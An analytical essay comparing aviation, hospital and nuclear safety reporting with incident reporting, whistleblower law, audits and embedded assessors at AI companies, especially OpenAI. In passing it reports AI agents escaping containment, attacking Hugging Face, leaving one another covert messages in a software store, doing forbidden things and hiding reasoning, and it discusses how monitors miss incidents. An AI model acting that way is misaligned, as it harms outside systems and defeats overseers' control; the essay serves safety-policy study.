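NASA concedes in a paper that voluntary reports are not a representative sample, and it does not verify them, according to its *ASRS Database Online*. Pilots have more reason to report the mistakes they think the FAA might notice. The reports can still be used to find hazards, though not to calculate how common a mistake is. If a badly placed sign confuses 100 pilots a year and only five report it, those five reports are enough reason to inspect the sign.

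A more serious objection is that many reports lead to no action. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) counts more than 2.3 million reports and 8,150 alerts, or about one alert for every 280 reports. NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert, though some do. After one in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X that pilots could miss in bad weather. Many of the other reports describe familiar mistakes. NASA's researchers can study these together, and pilots read about them in a monthly newsletter. NASA says ASRS reports contributed to the rule against unnecessary cockpit conversation at critical stages of a flight, but it admits that nobody can know how many accidents the system has prevented.

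Hospitals have a weaker defence. In the 2025 study, the inspector general had enough information to determine how hospitals responded to 48 of the captured events. Hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. They said they did not investigate the others because the harm was not preventable, was an expected risk of treatment, or had a known cause they had already dealt with. Those are sometimes good reasons, but a hospital that expects a complication may stop asking whether it could happen less often.

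Critics have also complained since the 1970s that immunity protects people who deserve punishment. Linda Connell, then the director of ASRS, told AOPA, the aircraft owners' and pilots' association, that the program's founders had to fight a "significant bureaucratic battle" for strong incentives. Langhorne Bond, who ran the FAA in the late 1970s, attacked the original, broader waiver as "blanket immunity", and the FAA narrowed it in 1979. A careless pilot could still report the same kind of mistake every few months, and once NASA has removed her name, nobody reading the database could tell that the reports came from one person.

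But the FAA would probably never have heard about most of those mistakes without the waiver. Suppose 100 pilots make the same error in a year. The FAA would catch five of them by itself, and 40 would describe what happened if it were safe to do so. With the waiver, the FAA gives up at most five suspensions and gets 40 explanations. The exchange would be less attractive if radar caught 80 of the 100, or if the fear of suspension made pilots much more careful.

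## Which of these reporting methods can AI companies use?

David Robinson, who helped draft OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 of its frontier-model launches, resigned after three and a half years. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026) reports that he argued in an essay for The Atlantic on October 3, 2026, that AI companies need safeguards more like those of nuclear power and aviation. OpenAI looks for problems in its existing systems and then improves its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes a passage in which Robinson wrote that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as systems become more capable.

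Robinson wanted several layers of backup and slow, careful planning, so that one person's mistake could not lead to a disaster. He wrote that AI companies don't know how to work this way, "but other people do" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). He did not accuse his former colleagues of laziness or bad faith. He also thought the debate should cover the companies' culture as well as particular rules and laws.

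*On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a critical commentary by thezvi, presents at length OpenAI's case for its approach, which the company calls iterative deployment. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most human work, to arrive at a single moment. It now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. If OpenAI is right, great caution about a weak model wastes a chance to learn. The company gives its early decision to withhold GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example of too much caution.

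The two sides disagree mainly about whether a company learns to prevent failures faster than the damage from each failure grows. Suppose each generation of models is half as likely as the last to cause a serious failure, but a failure does three times as much damage. The expected damage then rises by half with each generation. After four generations, a serious failure is one-sixteenth as likely but the expected damage is about five times as high, so a company that counts only its failures would wrongly conclude that it was becoming safer.

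Robinson's main example, the attack on Hugging Face, is also a problem for OpenAI's argument because most of the damage came from a prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so customers had no chance to find its faults. OpenAI did learn from the attack and changed its monitoring and rules, but only after Hugging Face had been harmed. OpenAI told Reuters that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

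### What carries over from aviation and nuclear power?

Checklists work best when engineers already know how a system fails. A pilot checks the flaps before take-off because crews have forgotten them and crashed. A frontier developer may replace its best model within months, and nobody can write a checklist item for an ability that no model has had yet. OpenAI similarly expects that formal safety arguments for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

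Reporting needs less advance knowledge than a checklist does. OpenAI's staff would not have had a checklist item for agents leaving one another messages in a software store, but someone noticed this in late May and could have reported it to the people in charge of incidents. NASA's form for pilots also has room for hazards that nobody has listed. But staff must still recognise that something is worth reporting, and hospital administrators said their staff had not recognised most of the harm that federal reviewers found.

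In *Building a Culture of Safety for AI* (2023), David Manheim, who studies AI risk and policy, gives three reasons why a safety culture is hard to create in AI. People in the field disagree about which risks deserve priority, they have few standard safety practices, and organisations change their cultures slowly.

Disagreement over priorities affects reporting because researchers may not agree that something went wrong. Two pilots who nearly collide both know that there was a problem. If a model hides part of its reasoning, one researcher may see an early sign of catastrophe, while another, who may well be the first researcher's boss, sees a formatting bug. The lack of standard practices makes this worse. A pilot can report that she was 400 feet below her assigned altitude, but a tester often has no agreed limit to compare her result with.

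Hiding who wrote a report is also harder at AI companies than at airlines, because so few people work on each AI system. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others by removing her name and flight details. But if a report describes a model escaping through a particular software store, people in the industry can guess the company, and the company can probably narrow the author down to a few people. An outside body would have to remove so much detail that the report might no longer help anyone fix the problem.

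### Near misses and separate reporting lines

An outside body that collected confidential reports of near misses would mainly help with problems that staff don't report. It could warn other developers about a weakness before it caused harm, as NASA does for airlines. The FAA encourages reporting by waiving penalties, but an AI employee usually has more to fear from her employer than from a regulator. The company would therefore have to promise in writing not to punish staff for honest mistakes they report, or for reporting them to the outside body.

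After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear operators set up something similar, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It inspects plants, keeps its ratings confidential and circulates lessons from incidents. The operators had a strong reason to cooperate, because one more serious accident could have turned the public against all of them. AI companies may be in the same position after the summer of 2026, but unlike most nuclear plants of that time, they compete directly for customers.

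The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, announced an agreement in March 2025 for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. The agreement could spread a warning that a company has already accepted. It does not help a tester whose team lead has dismissed the warning, because companies decide what to share.

A reporting line that bypasses the product team addresses the softening of results. In the invented example, three people summarised the tester's 3 successes in 20 attempts, and the result ended up as a green box. If she could send the original log to a safety executive or a board committee, the summaries would matter much less. The people writing them would also have to be more careful, since someone could compare their versions with hers.

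AI companies already have several separate reporting lines, with mixed results. OpenAI has had an anonymous hotline since 2024, but staff warnings about monitoring and security reached its top executives or board without getting the response the staff wanted. A separate line can prevent a middle manager from weakening a warning, but it does little when the people who receive the warning are under the same pressure to launch. Warnings need to go to someone who is judged on safety and must answer in writing by a fixed date.

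### Pay and registered tests

A company could also stop rewarding its safety staff for launches. This would reduce both the incentive to test too little and the incentive to soften results. But a safety team with no equity might earn far less than its colleagues, lose its best people and have less influence over the rest of the company.

The hypothetical tester had much more to lose from dismissal than from a delay. Replacing half of her shares with cash would halve both losses. The company could reduce the loss from dismissal much further by letting her shares continue to vest while an outside arbitrator reviewed any dismissal that followed a safety report. If the arbitrator found that the report had contributed to her dismissal, she would keep all her shares. OpenAI's 2024 promise not to cancel vested equity does not help someone whose shares are mostly unvested.

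Medical researchers have more experience than AI companies with registering tests before running them. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at large trials of treatments for heart disease funded by a US government institute. Of 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit. After 2000, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, only 2 of 25 did. Other practices also changed over those years, but registration makes it harder to measure several outcomes and report only the best one.

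A developer could register the number of attempts, the tools, the pass mark and the due date for results. It could then no longer run three versions of a danger test and report only the lowest score, and readers would notice a missing result. OpenAI already does part of this when it sets indicative thresholds before its automated tests. Registering with an outside body would add a date stamp the company could not change.

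The invented tester's result shows a risk in this method. Her tools were better than those used in the standard tests, so her finding would not have been in the register, and her lead could dismiss it for that reason. A good rule would restrict reassuring claims more than alarming ones. A company could not declare a model safe based on an unregistered test, but if such a test unexpectedly produced an alarming result, the company would still have to repeat it as a registered test before launch.

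### Auditors and embedded assessors

Internal auditors can check for softening without being experts on AI. They choose test logs at random and compare each with the summary that executives read. If 10% of summaries leave out something serious, an auditor who checks 30 has about a 96% chance of finding at least one. Most companies' safety frameworks still don't include this inexpensive check.

Outside evaluators can examine areas that a company's own staff have no reason to examine. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that assessors from four organisations would work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the organisations as Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, and covers topics including conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. Sam Altman had promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access".

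In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), researchers said the programme offered much less. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages, where they might see what staff are worried about. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to make its assessments deeper over time. The head of this work at OpenAI said the assessors have access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models.

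The programme's rule on whom assessors may talk to greatly limits its use as a channel for employees. Apollo's assessors may talk to people whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. They can ask OpenAI to approve more people. An employee who wanted to report something in confidence would therefore have to let OpenAI know that she was talking to them.

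The rule does help the employees it covers because, with an approved list, they know they are allowed to speak. That assurance is part of what the three dismissed researchers asked for. OpenAI could keep the list for technical secrets and still let anyone tell an assessor that a particular test deserves a closer look.

Outside evaluation has already produced at least one uncomfortable result. In November 2026, METR published a report on how much Anthropic was using AI to speed up its own model development. According to NPR, the report prompted concern about how close the leading companies are to AI that builds more powerful AI by itself. A developer worried only about its reputation would probably not have volunteered this finding in the same form.

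Who chooses and pays the evaluator also affects the result. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues describe an experiment in Gujarat, India, where factories hired the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone else repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

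Pollution is easier to measure than the danger of an AI model, and the experiment changed several things at once. But it suggests that a law on AI audits, such as the 2026 California bill that OpenAI came to support, would do much less good if it let the developer choose a lenient auditor, set a narrow scope and decide whether to renew the auditor's contract.

### Safety cases and release reviews

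A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, the rule the engineers on Challenger and Columbia needed. In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety documentation during training and described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

By November, OpenAI had made part of this routine. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees outside the research environment can use the model and another before its public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). In the first review, OpenAI tests whether the model behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect when it does not. In the second, it also examines alerts from employees' use of the model. OpenAI acknowledges that requiring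 stronger evidence slows its releases.

A vague concern has a better chance of being acted on in these reviews than the GPT-4o testers' concerns had in 2025. A tester who thinks a model "feels slightly off" no longer has to stop a launch by herself, because someone else has to show that the monitoring works. The reviews also happen earlier, when a delay is less disruptive. But OpenAI's own staff both write and judge the argument, and a person whose job is to complete a safety case can easily start looking for evidence that supports it.

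Safety cases can go badly wrong, as one did for the Nimrod, a patrol aircraft flown by Britain's Royal Air Force. BAE Systems finished the safety case less than two years before a Nimrod caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The people involved had assumed that the plane was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. BAE presented the work to its customer as complete without making clear that it had left many hazards unresolved.

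A second team assigned to attack the safety case could reduce this risk, much as a separate group at NASA tried to find faults in the shuttle's software. Anthropic asks staff to criticise its Risk Reports before executives decide. The critics are more likely to help if their managers reward them for finding serious faults and the chief executive sees their objections in the original wording.

### What the law protects

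Most older whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, but an AI employee may know about a serious danger that no law forbids. This was one of the complaints in the open letter of June 2024. The newer laws protect some people who report such dangers.

| Law | Who can get protection | What they can report | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | In force since January 1, 2026 |
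| EU AI Act, through the EU's whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act | Protection began on August 2, 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Current and former employees and contractors | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failures to deal with a substantial and specific danger | A bill, introduced in Congress in May 2025 |

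SB 53 would clearly cover the hypothetical tester, since assessing such risks is her job. It is less clear whether it would cover an engineer who maintains a software store and notices agents leaving messages in it. These provisions do not protect contractors. California's general whistleblower law protects all employees, but they normally need reason to believe that somebody has broken a law or regulation.

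A covered employee can take her concern to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. If the company punishes her for doing so, it bears most of the burden of proof, as employers of American nuclear workers do.

Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report internally. The company has to send the reporter a monthly update on its investigation and tell its officers and directors about such reports every quarter. Regular updates should help counter the common belief that speaking up changes nothing, but a company can send them without fixing the problem.

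The European rules protect more people. An employer with at least 50 workers must have an internal channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give a substantive response within three months. People can also go straight to the authorities, and in some cases to the press, such as when the public is in imminent danger. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an online tool for anonymously reporting breaches of the AI Act. It is uncertain how much all this would help someone who works in San Francisco under an American contract.

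Senator Chuck Grassley's bill would give American workers nationwide something closer to the European protection. They could complain to the Department of Labor, and go to a federal court if the department did not decide within 180 days. An employee who won her case could get her job back with double the pay she had lost, and no employment contract could take these rights away. The bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

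### When must a company report an incident?

Whistleblower laws protect people who choose to report, while incident rules require companies to report. SB 53 normally gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which it defines narrowly. Besides cases involving deaths or injuries, the definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if this greatly increases catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to produce it. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

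Because the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, whether OpenAI had to report it under SB 53 may depend on whether its agents' behaviour counts as deception and how much more harm they could have caused. California sued OpenAI over the attack in November 2026. The first page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other laws, so the suit may still rely on SB 53.

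Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, has shorter deadlines for some events. A company should make its first report within two days if a model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, within five if there is a serious cybersecurity breach, within ten if someone dies and within 15 if there is other serious harm. But the AI Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and the Hugging Face attack came from a test.

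OpenAI's own rules leave a similar gap. Its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with both sets of law, covers released models and, in some cases, models in internal use that might get around human oversight. But a company's most dangerous models are often ones it has not yet released. The framework's procedure for handling incidents is sensible. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitors, employees and users can all flag an incident, and a response team then works out its cause and scope.

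Deadlines can also reward companies for weak monitoring. California's 15-day deadline starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a developer that monitors poorly discovers fewer incidents and has fewer deadlines to meet. Regulators could correct for this by requiring a minimum level of monitoring, or by asking how long each incident went unnoticed.

### Do employees trust the channels?

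OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024, five months after the dispute over its exit agreements. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, graded seven AI companies on safety and found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing a policy lets outsiders check whether it covers contractors, protects people whose concerns turn out to be mistaken, and gives people another place to report if the company does nothing.

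A published policy is a promise, and there is much less evidence about whether employees believe it. Most of that evidence is indirect. The people who described security complaints to Reuters had tried the internal routes before they spoke to a journalist. Nearly everyone who discussed unreleased models with Axios stayed anonymous. These people are not typical, since someone whose concern the company resolved has little reason to call a reporter.

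Companies could measure trust in their reporting channels at little expense. They could track what share of people using an anonymous channel choose to give their names, which should rise if people see that earlier reporters came to no harm. They could also count how many concerns first reach the company through the press. Starting in 2027, California's attorney general must publish yearly anonymised figures on the reports that covered employees make to the state. A small number of reports could mean that internal channels work well or that people are afraid to report, so interpreting the figures will also require surveys.

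### Tens of thousands of incidents

A reporting system for AI would have to handle a large number of reports. On September 26, 2026, Axios reported that tens of thousands of incidents were under investigation. NASA handles more aviation reports than that every year, at roughly $24 each. At that price, 30,000 reports would cost $720,000. Even if a specialist took an hour to read each AI report, at $100 an hour, the total would be $3 million, which a frontier developer can easily afford.

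Finding enough people with the right skills would be harder, so software would probably do the first sorting. Suppose 300 of the 30,000 incidents are serious, and a monitor correctly flags 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Staff then have to read 1,755 incidents, of which 270 are serious. The other 30 serious incidents are among the more than 28,000 that nobody reads. A random check of 1,000 of those would find about one of the 30 on average, so a company could easily conclude that it had missed nothing.

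The total also depends on what counts as an incident. A pilot's report usually describes one event, while a single faulty setting can lead hundreds of agents to do the same forbidden thing in an afternoon. A company could count that as one incident or several hundred. Engineers need only one report to fix the setting, but anyone estimating the harm to outsiders needs to know about every system the agents entered.

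California alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). The state says that OpenAI disclosed only 28 of at least 80 incidents (Focal News, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies*). It also accuses the company of obstructing state investigations (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). No court has yet tested these allegations. The gap between 28 and 80 could come from concealment, different definitions, or incidents that OpenAI was still investigating.

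A developer could avoid much of this argument by sorting incidents into levels before it knows how many there are. The lowest level might be for a model that tries something forbidden and fails, the next for a model that gets past one safeguard but stays inside the company, and the highest for a model that reaches anyone else's systems. The company would publish the count at every level and disclose each incident at the highest. The lower levels are near misses, and a rising count there could be good news, as it can be with hospital errors.

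Under OpenAI's November rules, employees can flag an incident for possible public disclosure, and disagreements go to the Safety Advisory Group. This gives testers a formal way to object when the company wants to withhold an incident. But company leaders appoint the group's members, and disclosure could embarrass those leaders. The embedded assessors would be better placed to settle these disputes if OpenAI let them see every incident and publish how many it had decided not to disclose.
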